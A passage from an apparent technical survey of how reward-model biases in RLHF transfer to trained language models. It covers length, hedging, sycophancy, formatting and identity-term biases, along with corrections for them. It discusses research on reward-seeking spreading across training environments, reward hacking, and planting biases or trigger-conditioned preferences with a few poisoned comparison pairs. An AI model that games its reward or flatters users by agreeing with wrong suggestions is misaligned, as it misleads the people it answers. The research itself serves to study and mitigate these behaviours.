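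How far such changes spread to other prompts depends on the network and the training data, and we can't predict it from the reward or β. To detect the spread, researchers need to check prompts where the suspected bias can't affect the reward. If a word has become more common there too, the reward on those prompts can't explain the increase.

### When one adjustment fits every context

Some changes after RLHF look simple enough to describe with a list of words that the model now uses more or less often. Cohen and colleagues examine when such a description is accurate. They leave the model unchanged and give each token its own fixed number, which they add to that token's logit at every step, whatever the prompt or the text so far. Many commercial interfaces let customers make this adjustment, known as a logit bias.

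The fixed adjustment reproduces the tilt exactly if log W is the sum of a term that depends only on the candidate token and a term that depends only on the preceding text. The second term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the model converts logits into probabilities. This condition holds if, for example, each use of a word earns a fixed bonus and the choice of one token doesn't affect the rewards available later. In real text, that choice usually does affect later rewards, because one word changes which words are likely to follow.

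In the list example, a single adjustment comes fairly close to the tilt. Adding 2 to the logit of the token that begins a list raises the frequency of lists from 50% to 88% after "Certainly" and from 10% to 45% after "The", exactly as the tilt does. But "Certainly" stays at 10% of openings, so lists reach 49% of answers overall instead of 55%. We could correct the opening by adding 0.94 to the logit of "Certainly", but the model would then also write the word more often in the middle of answers, where it doesn't lead to a list. The adjustment for lists would similarly make a second and a third list more likely, although the reward model rewards only one.

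A ban on a word shows more clearly how context matters. Suppose 20% of answers open with "What the", 90% of those continue with a curse word, and no other answers contain one. Under the tilt for a strict ban, "What the" falls to 2.4% of openings. A fixed adjustment can also rule out the curse word, but "What the" stays at 20% of openings, and the model then has to continue with words it would seldom have chosen.

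Cohen and colleagues bound how much reward the fixed adjustment is guaranteed to gain over the unmodified model:

gain ≥ (V / R) × (1 − e^(−R/β)) − R × ε × √(T / 8)

V is the average variance of the reward under the reference model, R is the range of the reward, T is the number of tokens, and ε is the largest error in the adjustment, measured across the whole vocabulary. The first term is a guaranteed gain for the full tilt, and the second is the loss from using the same adjustment everywhere. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the first term can't exceed 0.25. With 512 tokens, the second term is 8 × ε, so ε must be below about 0.03 for the bound to guarantee any gain. An error that small is hard to achieve in every context across a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

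The method works better than this bound suggests. Cohen and colleagues estimate the adjustment from sampled answers, giving more weight to tokens that lead to high rewards and correcting for how often the model chose each token. The adjusted models outperformed the base models on tests of mathematics and reasoning. They expect the method to be especially suited to controlling length, since it can make stopping and formatting tokens more likely even though it can't identify which steps of an argument are necessary.

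A fixed adjustment to token probabilities can imitate some reward biases much better than others. A bonus for bold text or a favourite word may raise the probability of similar tokens across many prompts. A bonus for agreeing with the user raises different tokens on different prompts, because the agreeing answer is "yes" to one person and "no" to another. The policy could therefore become much more likely to agree without any change in the overall frequency of either word.

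### Why traits spread during training

In the previous section's formula, a feature's share of answers changes with k at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) examines why some traits become more common during actual reinforcement learning, and which training pressures are responsible. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring these pressures, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The aim is to replace qualitative arguments about how undesirable traits arise with measurements that could identify their causes.

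The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments (types of training task together with their scoring), such as seeking reward. The ideal tilt doesn't predict this, because its formula gives the best policy for each prompt separately. Adding new types of task doesn't change the best policy for the original ones, so variety can matter only if learning on one task affects behaviour on another. The formula also leaves out computing power, because it describes an optimum that training may never reach.

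An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. It divides answers into those in which the model reasons about how to obtain reward and those in which it relies on task-specific skills. If the reward-seeking answers earn more on average, they become more common. The same happens under the ideal tilt as k increases, but there each answer's reward is fixed and only the probabilities change. In the toy model, both kinds of answer can also improve with practice. If the task-specific skills improve quickly enough, they close the gap in reward before reward-seeking becomes common, and it stops spreading.

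The toy model then adds transfer between environments. When reward-seeking transfers well and task-specific skills hardly transfer at all, each new environment speeds up the spread of reward-seeking in every environment but does little to spread the skills. Above a critical number of environments, reward-seeking outcompetes the skills. This number is higher the rarer reward-seeking is at the start. Simulations of up to 10,000 environments, with varied starting conditions and degrees of similarity, gave the same qualitative result.

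The post calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic. It assumes that every answer is one of two kinds, that the effects of different environments add linearly, and that better task-specific skills don't make reward-seeking answers more successful. A reader objected that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks but isn't a form of reward-seeking, so usefulness across many tasks isn't enough to distinguish reward-seeking from a skill like arithmetic. The post agrees that the same reasoning applies to other habits that are rewarded in enough of the training environments.

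A preference for lists could be such a habit. If a reward model overvalues lists on many kinds of prompt, and learning to write them on one kind carries over to others, a varied training run might spread lists faster than the bonus on any one prompt would suggest. The ideal tilt predicts that variety makes no difference, so an experiment could distinguish the two accounts by varying the number of prompt types while keeping the bonus and the amount of training fixed. *Physics of RL* recommends this kind of controlled test on small language models, where researchers can measure or even set the gap in reward and the degree of transfer. It considers existing large training runs too complicated for testing the assumptions one by one.

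## Which biases do reward models have?

The bonus for lists in these examples is invented. Researchers test real reward models for bias by comparing the scores they give to answers that differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible.

Fein and colleagues did this with five open reward models. Three come from Skywork and share a training pipeline, but they start from different language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), also starts from Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a network that processes text but doesn't generate it. It is far weaker than the others, picking the best answer 26% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 89% for the strongest of the five.

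### Five tests on five models

The length test uses the school mathematics problems described earlier. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one just as often when the correct answer is padded as when it is concise. The table also includes results for hedging and agreement.

| Reward model | Picks concise correct answer over wrong one | Picks padded correct answer over wrong one | Accuracy lost when correct answer is hedged | Agrees with user's wrong suggestion |
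|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

DeBERTa picks the concise correct answer no more often than chance, so its 84% accuracy on the padded version comes from a preference for longer answers. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and padding lowers their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can overcorrect.

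The newer models don't penalise length everywhere. When Fein and colleagues scored 64 ordinary answers to each of 807 mathematics problems, the newer models' rewards had almost no correlation with length. On the everyday requests in the AlpacaEval benchmark, three of the four gave slightly higher rewards to longer answers to the same prompt, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. The newer models may be penalising padding, or flaws that the rewriting introduced, more than length itself.

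For the hedging test, Fein and colleagues took questions from four benchmarks and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A reward model may reasonably score a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one, but it should score both above a wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork's Llama model preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged correct one nearly three-quarters of the time.

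The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model identified the right answer. On questions that Skywork's Llama model got wrong, it still scored the direct wording of the correct answer above the hedged wording in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Training on such a reward encourages a policy to use confident wording whether or not it can answer correctly.

Fein and colleagues tested for position bias by moving the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions. On mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 28 points for DeBERTa and 8 to 17 points for the newer models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was 5 points or less for the newer models. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence instead, DeBERTa did better if the correct option came last, while the newer models did better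 if it came first.

To test agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues took questions on which the reward model already scored the correct option highest, then added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong option. The reward models favored the user's suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Using only these questions makes the result more informative, because deferring to the user can be sensible when a reward model would otherwise choose wrongly. But the test still includes questions on which the correct option led by only a small margin, where some deference might still be reasonable. DeBERTa's 63% probably includes some general instability, because even when the user suggested the correct option, DeBERTa stopped scoring it highest about 40% of the time.

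The last test was for bias toward the writing style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable the text was under one language model compared with the median of nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Unlike the other tests, this one doesn't hold quality fixed, so some of the correlation may be because answers resembling Qwen2.5's are better.

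### Removing a bias from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the biases without retraining. Their method changes the activations at the last token, the long list of numbers that the output layer converts into a score. To correct for length, they average these activations over many padded answers, subtract the average over the concise versions, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, d, that represents padding. They then remove the part of each answer's activations, h, that lies along this direction:

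corrected h = h − α × (d · h) × d

The dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries, and α sets the strength of the correction, usually 1. If the output layer is linear with weights w, the effect on the score is

corrected reward = reward − α × (d · h) × (w · d)

Suppose w · d is 0.5, and a padded answer lies 3 units along d and its concise version 1 unit. The correction subtracts 1.5 from the padded answer's reward and 0.5 from the concise one's, which removes a bonus of 1.0 for padding. If the reward model penalises padding, w · d is negative and the same formula adds reward to the padded answer. The procedure can therefore correct both DeBERTa and the newer models without anyone specifying the direction of the bias.

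After the correction, DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell from 84% to 47%, close to its accuracy on concise ones. Accuracy on padded answers rose from 56% to 76% for AllenAI's model but by only 2 points for Skywork's Llama model. The same method reduced the hedging penalty to less than 2 points in the newer models and slightly reversed it in DeBERTa. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point.

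The method requires the bias to lie mostly along one direction, as length bias does. In the newer models, a simple linear classifier distinguished padded answers from concise ones almost perfectly. After Fein and colleagues removed a single direction, a second classifier did little better than chance in AllenAI's model, though some information about length remained in the smallest Skywork model. The results for hedging were similar.

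Agreement is harder to correct because some of it is useful. A correction should lower the reward for agreeing with a wrong suggestion without changing the reward for agreeing with a right one. In most of the models, however, the classifier could barely distinguish these two kinds of agreement, so subtracting the agreement direction affects both. On BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks, the correction reduced how often Skywork's Qwen3 8B model sided with a wrong suggestion from 37% to 16%. But among questions that this model would otherwise have got wrong, the share where a right suggestion helped also fell, from 57% to 17%. On mathematics, the correction made AllenAI's model agree with wrong suggestions more often, up from 76% to 89%.

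Part of this loss is unavoidable, since a reward that ignores the user's suggestion can't benefit from a good one. A correction would need information about whether the suggestion is correct to avoid the rest, and the agreement direction doesn't provide it.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with a related method, which edits the weights of the output layer instead of the activations. For a linear output layer, the two edits are equivalent if their direction and strength match. The method differs in how it chooses the direction, sets a separate strength for each feature, and combines up to four corrections for each new dataset. The features include length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8, 18 and 7 points on three benchmarks of misleading surface features. These averages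 combine many biases and don't show whether the method preserves helpful agreement while reducing the harmful kind.

Fein and colleagues also tested their length correction by having each reward model choose the best of 64 answers from a policy. On mathematics, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, and accuracy with the newer reward models changed by 0.2 points or less. On AlpacaEval, four of the five reward models chose better answers with the correction and AllenAI's chose worse ones, according to an evaluation that adjusts for length.

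An easy mistake in such evaluations is to pool the answers to different prompts. When Fein and colleagues did this for an earlier length correction, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, three of the five reward models ended up with a stronger correlation than before, now in favour of short answers. The pooled figure was misleading because only reward differences between answers to the same prompt affect the optimal policy.

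### Scoring every possible word

Tests on matched pairs can only find biases that someone thought to look for. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2. Sorting the scores shows which of all possible single-token answers each model rates highest and lowest.

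Christian and colleagues found that reward models tended to give more common words higher scores. This was true of all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing and of seven when it asked for the "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so they repeated the analysis controlling for how positive each word is. The effect then appeared in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst".

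Where a reward model favors common words, the tilt would add to any advantage those words already have in the reference model. If the reward rises by a for each unit of log frequency, then exp(k × r) contains the factor frequency^(k × a). With k × a = 0.5, a word 100 times as common as another gains a further factor of 10 over it. Christian and colleagues suggest that this preference may contribute to the generic style of many language models.

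The wording of the question also changed how finely the models distinguished between words. For the question about the best thing, most of the models' scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones. For the question about the worst thing, the average pattern reversed, though only half of the models showed the reversal. Evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions and many tokens scored badly on both, so the "worst" scores weren't simply the "best" scores reversed.

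Christian and colleagues worry that reward models may learn to distinguish poorly among bad answers because human raters usually choose the better answer rather than the worse one. That would be a problem when the policy has only bad answers to choose from. When good answers are available, RLHF gives little weight to bad ones, so small errors in their relative scores matter less.

Most troublingly, some reward models give identity groups very low scores. One Gemma-based model placed "blacks" among its lowest-scoring answers to the "greatest thing" question, alongside slurs and words for violent crimes, and a Llama-based model did the same with "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with a website where about 12,500 users had ranked about 7,500 things, people and concepts. The users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked the term around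 6,600th on average. The website's users aren't a representative sample, but this gap is much larger than the gaps for most other items.

Christian and colleagues propose that reward models learn to penalise identity terms because these terms often occur in hateful text, which raters reject. A longer search on one model fits this explanation, as it found "Jews" in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" questions. If the low scores reflected a negative association with the group, the word should score well as an answer to the second question. Low scores on both suggest a penalty for mentioning the group at all. A policy trained on this reward might avoid discussing such groups even when a user needs it to.

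### What reward models inherit from pretraining

The token scores also differed by base model. A Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "love" highest, whereas a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored "freedom" highest. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated where this difference comes from.

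Researchers used a psychology dictionary of words related to agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion, such as "love" and "friends". They tested ten reward models on 27 versions of a question asking for the best thing. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The difference was moderate, and the two families overlapped. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

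Neither "love" nor "freedom" is the correct answer, so this test can't show which family is biased. But if two reward models learn from the same comparisons and still differ consistently, something other than the comparisons must cause the difference. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama themselves assign to these words, both before and after instruction training.

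They also wanted to compare the language models across the whole vocabulary, treating the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities as an implied reward, as DPO does. But in practice, the largest log-ratios belong to tokens that both models almost never write. If one model gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a million, the log-ratio is 6.9, compared with 1.6 for a word that goes from 10% to 50%.

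Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, p and q:

mixture-weighted log-ratio = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The word now scores 0.48 and the symbol about 0.000003. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of each score. The weighted score identifies the tokens whose change a user could notice, but it no longer estimates the reward, because the tilt depends on the unweighted ratio.

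To check the measure, they trained Gemma 2 2B to answer such questions with ten words related to authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". On test questions in the same format as the training data, the measure ranked these words as the top ten, while the unweighted log-ratio did not recover all of them. When they compared the ordinary Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" gained most and "Love" lost most. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size. All 21 comparisons use the "greatest thing" question, so they don't establish a general difference in values.

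### How much preference data removes the inherited bias

To test whether preference training erases the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. During training, Gemma's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", while Llama's rose for communion words such as "families".

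They then varied the amount of data, using 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. The choice of dataset made little difference. Reward models based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words even more than Gemma's did, and the gap between Qwen and Llama persisted at every amount of data.

Another developer's reward models still showed a large gap between those built on Gemma and those built on Llama after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. But the training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences. A run of the same size without that feature is needed to tell whether the method or the base model is responsible.

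### Where the biases come from

These results point to three sources of reward bias: the raters, the selection of pairs they compare, and the pretrained network. Raters are the most obvious source. If they choose the more confident or agreeable of two equally good answers, a reward model that fits their choices will favour those answers too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions also matter, because raters who label distressing material for hours may come to favour more soothing answers.

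If strain systematically pushes raters toward soothing answers, more labels won't remove the bias. Suppose rested raters choose the soothing answer in 50% of otherwise equal pairs and strained raters choose it in 60%. If half the labels come from strained raters, the overall rate is 55%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of a soothing answer by 7.4. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a plan for testing this hypothesis but haven't yet measured the effect. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers.

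The selection of pairs can create a bias even if every rater judges perfectly. If raters care only about accuracy, but the longer answer in most pairs comes from a stronger model, longer answers will win most comparisons and the reward model may learn to reward length. Pair selection is also the proposed explanation for the low scores of identity terms, and researchers have used it to plant formatting biases on purpose. The reversed length bias in newer models is consistent with this too, since their developers had changed the data to counter the older bias. That comparison isn't controlled, though, because DeBERTa also differs from the newer models in size and design.

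The evidence for the pretrained network's influence is the most direct, because Christian and colleagues changed the network while holding the data and training settings fixed. Fein and colleagues' tests of Skywork models offer a similar but rougher comparison. When the prompt listed the answer options for a mathematics question in a sentence, moving the correct option from first to last changed accuracy by 24 points for the Llama version and 7.5 points for the Qwen3 version of the same size.

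How to fix a bias depends on its source. New raters won't correct an unbalanced selection of response pairs, and neither new raters nor better pairs will fully remove a preference inherited from the network the reward model was initialized from unless there is enough data to outweigh it. If a released reward model's training data is private, outsiders can usually measure a bias but not tell which source produced it.

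### From scores to a trained policy

The main limitation of both studies by Christian and colleagues, and of Fein and colleagues' tests, is that they score answers without training a policy on the scores. Fein and colleagues come closest to training one with best-of-64 sampling, but they acknowledge that they don't examine how far a policy would learn the biases. A reward model may heavily penalise a hedged answer, but if the reference model would almost never write that answer, the penalty would barely change the output. One-word answers are even less like what policies usually produce.

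Most of the results are also rates, such as how often one answer scores higher than another, so they don't measure the size of the reward differences, which varies widely between models. On RewardBench 2, the average reward difference between good and bad answers is 2.8 for AllenAI's model and 20.2 for one of the Skywork models. Correcting a bias can change the scale of the rewards. The hedging correction reduced that Skywork model's average difference to 5.2, so a developer who left β unchanged would also weaken the reward for good answers.

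Liu and colleagues trained policies with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, both before and after correcting it. With the original reward, the average answer from Qwen3 4B grew from 274 words to 331, and its sycophancy score, assigned by Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 0.06 to 0.08. With the corrected reward, answers averaged 285 words and the score was 0.04. The pattern was the same for Llama 3.2 3B. The sycophancy scores are all low, but the changes suggest that linear corrections can reduce agreement in a policy, even though Fein and colleagues couldn't isolate the harmful kind.

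Correcting one bias can also cause a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with Skywork's Llama reward model, which has a strong bias against hedging (a 27-point loss of accuracy on hedged answers in the table). When they added a length penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, even though the reward model had the same bias against hedging.

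## Does a bias planted in the reward appear in the model's output?

A released model's tendency to write lists could come from its pretraining text, its example answers, its reward or several of these. Planting a bias removes most of this ambiguity. Researchers train two reward models on data that differ only in a few added comparisons that favor lists, then train a policy on each, using the same starting model, prompts and settings. If the policy trained on the biased reward writes more lists, and the difference is too large to be chance variation between runs, the added comparisons caused it. If the researchers also know how much reward the planted feature adds, they can check both the direction and the size of the change against the tilt formula.

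### Planting a preference for lists and bold text

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a preference for formatting in a reward model's training data and traced it to the policy. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset rated by GPT-4, and removed examples containing the format under study. They then added a few pairs of answers, identical except that one had a list or bold text, and labelled the formatted answer as better. The base model and the rest of the data stayed the same. To measure the bias, they counted how often each reward model scored the formatted answer higher in 200 pairs of the same kind.

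| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Seven planted pairs per thousand were therefore enough to create a strong bias. The cleaning may have made this easier, because it left no comparisons in which a formatted answer lost. The same number of pairs might have less effect in ordinary data, where formatted answers sometimes lose.

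Zhang and colleagues conclude that the unplanted model still has a significant bias towards bold. However, its 57.5% preference for bold is only about two standard errors above 50% with 200 pairs. Another of their reward models, trained after a similar deletion, preferred bold 49% of the time.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) extends this first step to more kinds of bias, relating imbalances in the training data to errors in the preference models trained on it. Its remedy is to add training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature is rejected.

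### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues first trained policies from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a finished chat model that already used lists and bold text often. For each of about 59,000 prompts, the model wrote five answers, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and they trained the policy on that pair with offline DPO. They repeated this with four reward models: one without planted pairs, one biased towards lists, one towards bold and one towards both. As expected, the policy trained with the bold-biased reward model used more bold text than the one trained without planted pairs, and the policy trained with both biases used more of both formats.

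But the supposedly clean reward also raised both formats above their starting rates. This is probably because the test pairs hold the content fixed, whereas in a policy's own answers lists can become more common alongside something else the reward scores highly, such as thoroughness. A before-and-after comparison alone would therefore have overstated the effect of the planted bias, since the run with the clean reward shows that part of the rise has another cause.

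Best-of-N sampling gave the same pattern without any training. When the reward model was biased towards bold text and lists, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The reward model without the planted bias also raised both shares, though typically by less.

In their second set of runs, Zhang and colleagues started with a model that had been through only SFT and almost never used bold. They trained it with the reward model that had both biases, which preferred bold in 83% of test pairs and lists in 80%. Offline DPO used answers from the starting model only. Iterative DPO, an online version, collected new answers from the current policy in each of three rounds.

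| Policy | Answers with bold | Odds of bold multiplied by | Answers with lists | Odds of a list multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.37% | | 27.0% | |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 12 | 44.8% | 2.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 99 | 55.6% | 3.4 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 79 | 46.9% | 2.4 |

After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did on 60,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth in later rounds to exploration, since an online method keeps generating new answers that exploit the reward. They also replaced the reference model after each round, and under the tilt formula that alone would make the shifts from each round add up. Three rounds, each as strong as the offline run, would raise the log-odds of bold text by 7.4. The measured rise was 4.6, so the later rounds added less than the first.

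This second set has no run with the clean reward, so we can't tell from the table how much of the increase came from the planted pairs. Ordinary preference data can apparently produce as much formatting as a deliberate attack. Two models from other projects started from the same SFT model, and their reward models were trained on larger preference datasets with nothing planted. The one trained with iterative DPO used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%, and the one trained with PPO used bold in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%.

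In these experiments, the reward model's preferences predicted the direction of the change but not its size. The reward model preferred bold and lists about equally often, yet the odds of bold rose far more than the odds of lists. This can happen because a win rate doesn't measure the size of the reward gap. In the PPO run, if the penalty weight β stayed at its initial value of 0.01, a bonus of 0.1 for bold would raise its share from 0.37% to about 99% at the optimum. In that case, either the average bonus was much smaller, about 0.04, or training stopped well short of the optimum.

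### Separating format from quality

When Zhang and colleagues deleted every answer with lists or bold text to clean a reward model, they lost 57% of their pairs, and average accuracy on the four categories of RewardBench fell by 6 points.

They also tried a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, whose sum has to explain the preference labels. An extra term in the loss pushes the format score to correlate with the number of list items or bold words, and the quality score not to:

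extra loss = |correlation(quality score, count)| − correlation(format score, count)

The developer can then use the quality score alone as the reward. Fewer than 2% of answers contain bold text, and a correlation means little in a batch where almost every count is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs by whether they contained the format and skipped the extra term when no pair in a batch did.

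With this change, the preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Average accuracy rose by about a point. They used the corrected reward to re-rank existing models, not to train a new one. Training on it might not remove the bias, since in their experiment with the clean reward, a reward model that was nearly neutral on matched pairs still produced a policy that wrote more lists.

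### How much of a planted bias gets through

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which aims to detect whether a developer has trained on private documents, measures a planted preference in both the reward model and the policy. The planted feedback favours a distinctive kind of answer whenever the prompt includes a document with a trigger. With the question and answer held fixed, the trigger raised the reward by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, while a comparison reward model showed almost no such effect. The corresponding shifts in the policy were about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% and 23% of the reward differences. The paper describes reinforcement learning as a lossy channel that transmits only part of a preference.

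This percentage is hard to generalise because, in the tilt formula, the ratio between a reward difference and the resulting change in frequency isn't fixed. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers have a feature that earns a bonus of 0.48. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises that share by 9 percentage points, which is only 18% of the bonus even though training has lost none of the signal. At β = 0.1, the share rises by 77 points, which is more than the bonus itself. To find out whether training lost part of the signal, we would need to compare the trained policy with the optimum for its own β and starting rate.

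*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is better suited to such a comparison because the researchers set the size of the bias themselves and so know it exactly. One judge scores answers without the target bias, and a second returns 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the first score plus α times the second. The researchers repeat this procedure for four biases on several datasets. In a run with a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy would raise the feature's log-odds by α/β if the feature were unrelated to the rest of the reward.

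### A reward for following hints

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tests a case where the formula does predict the size of the effect, using multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". Suppose training adds a reward R whenever the model chooses the hinted answer, right or wrong. Under the tilt, the hinted answer's log-odds rise by exactly R/β, and the relative probabilities of the other answers don't change.

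This prediction compares the model before and after training on the same hinted prompt. A user of a finished model sees a different comparison, between its answers with and without the hint. Guo and colleagues connect the two with an identity:

final response to the hint = A + B − C

A is the starting model's response to the hint, B is the change training makes on the hinted prompt, and C is the change training makes on the same prompt without the hint, all in log-odds. For example, suppose an answer's log-odds start at −1.0 without the hint and −0.5 with it, so A is 0.5. If training moves them to −0.7 without the hint and 1.0 with it, then C is 0.3 and B is 1.5. The finished model's response to the hint is the difference between 1.0 and −0.7, or 1.7. At the optimum B equals R/β, but the finished model's response also depends on A and C.

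Guo and colleagues tested this on a small transformer with 800 artificial questions. They first trained it with hints from two sources. One source carried no information, so the model barely learned to follow it. The other was right 47.5% of the time, against 25% by chance, and raised the hinted answer's log-odds by 1. They then rewarded the model equally for following either source, with R = 1 and β = 0.6, which predicts a B of 1.67. There were few enough possible outputs to calculate every probability exactly, so the measurements had no sampling noise.

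After 5,000 updates, the model followed the uninformative source substantially, though still less than the informative one. The average divergence from the predicted optimum had fallen from 0.216 to 0.030. Answers to prompts without hints also drifted, even though this stage of training included no such prompts, because the network uses the same weights for prompts with and without hints.

This drift can look like a difference in suggestibility between questions. Among answers with a final unhinted probability of 10% to 90%, the correlation between responses to the two sources fell from 0.80 to 0.32 when Guo and colleagues removed the drift. They chose the 5,000-update checkpoint because its curves resembled those of real language models, so that resemblance isn't independent evidence.

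Guo and colleagues tested three real models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, they chose 800 pairs of a question and a suggested answer, kept the order of the options fixed, and sampled 200 to 500 answers with and without each hint. In Qwen, a hint from a dog raised the suggested answer's log-odds by an average of 2.4, enough to raise its probability from 20% to 73%. A hint from a professor raised them by 3.9. The average shift was nearly constant for answers that had a probability between 10% and 90% without the hint, as a tilt of fixed strength would imply.

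Raising only the suggested answer's probability accounted for 95% to 99% of the divergence between the hinted and unhinted distributions. This figure slightly overstates how well the theory fits, because the researchers fitted a separate shift to each case. The proportions among the other three answers are a stricter test, and they stayed the same only approximately. In Qwen, odds of 3 to 1 between two unsuggested answers became about 3.5 to 1. A model with one strength for each source and one susceptibility for each question also predicted responses to source-question pairs left out of the fitting. Its error was about a quarter to a third as large as that of a model using only the source's strength.

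None of this establishes that a reward caused the hint-following in these three models. Guo and colleagues didn't have the training checkpoints needed to measure A, B and C, and they present reward training only as a candidate mechanism. The shape of the shift doesn't distinguish reward training from Bayesian updating either. A reader who applied Bayes' rule, treating the hint as evidence of a given reliability, would also raise the suggested answer's log-odds by a constant and leave the proportions of the other answers relative to each other unchanged.

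The Bayesian explanation, that the models weigh a hint by how reliable its source is, can be tested by stating that reliability in the prompt. A source that is right 25% of the time on four-option questions carries no information, yet its hints raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by 2.7 in Qwen and 1.6 in Gemma. Even hints from a "malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised them by about 0.4. The models were therefore not weighing the hints by their stated reliability. A reward for agreement could explain this, but so could general training to do what a prompt asks. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the malicious suggestion as an instruction, which fits the second explanation.

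### Length

The early experiments on length remain informative because they replaced the reward and kept the rest of the procedure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B models with PPO on three datasets. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, a set of general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on a set of conversations. By comparing answers of similar length before and after training, they estimated that 2% of the gain in reward on WebGPT, 53% on Stack Exchange and 27% on the conversations came from something other than length.

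They then discarded the learned reward and scored answers on length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

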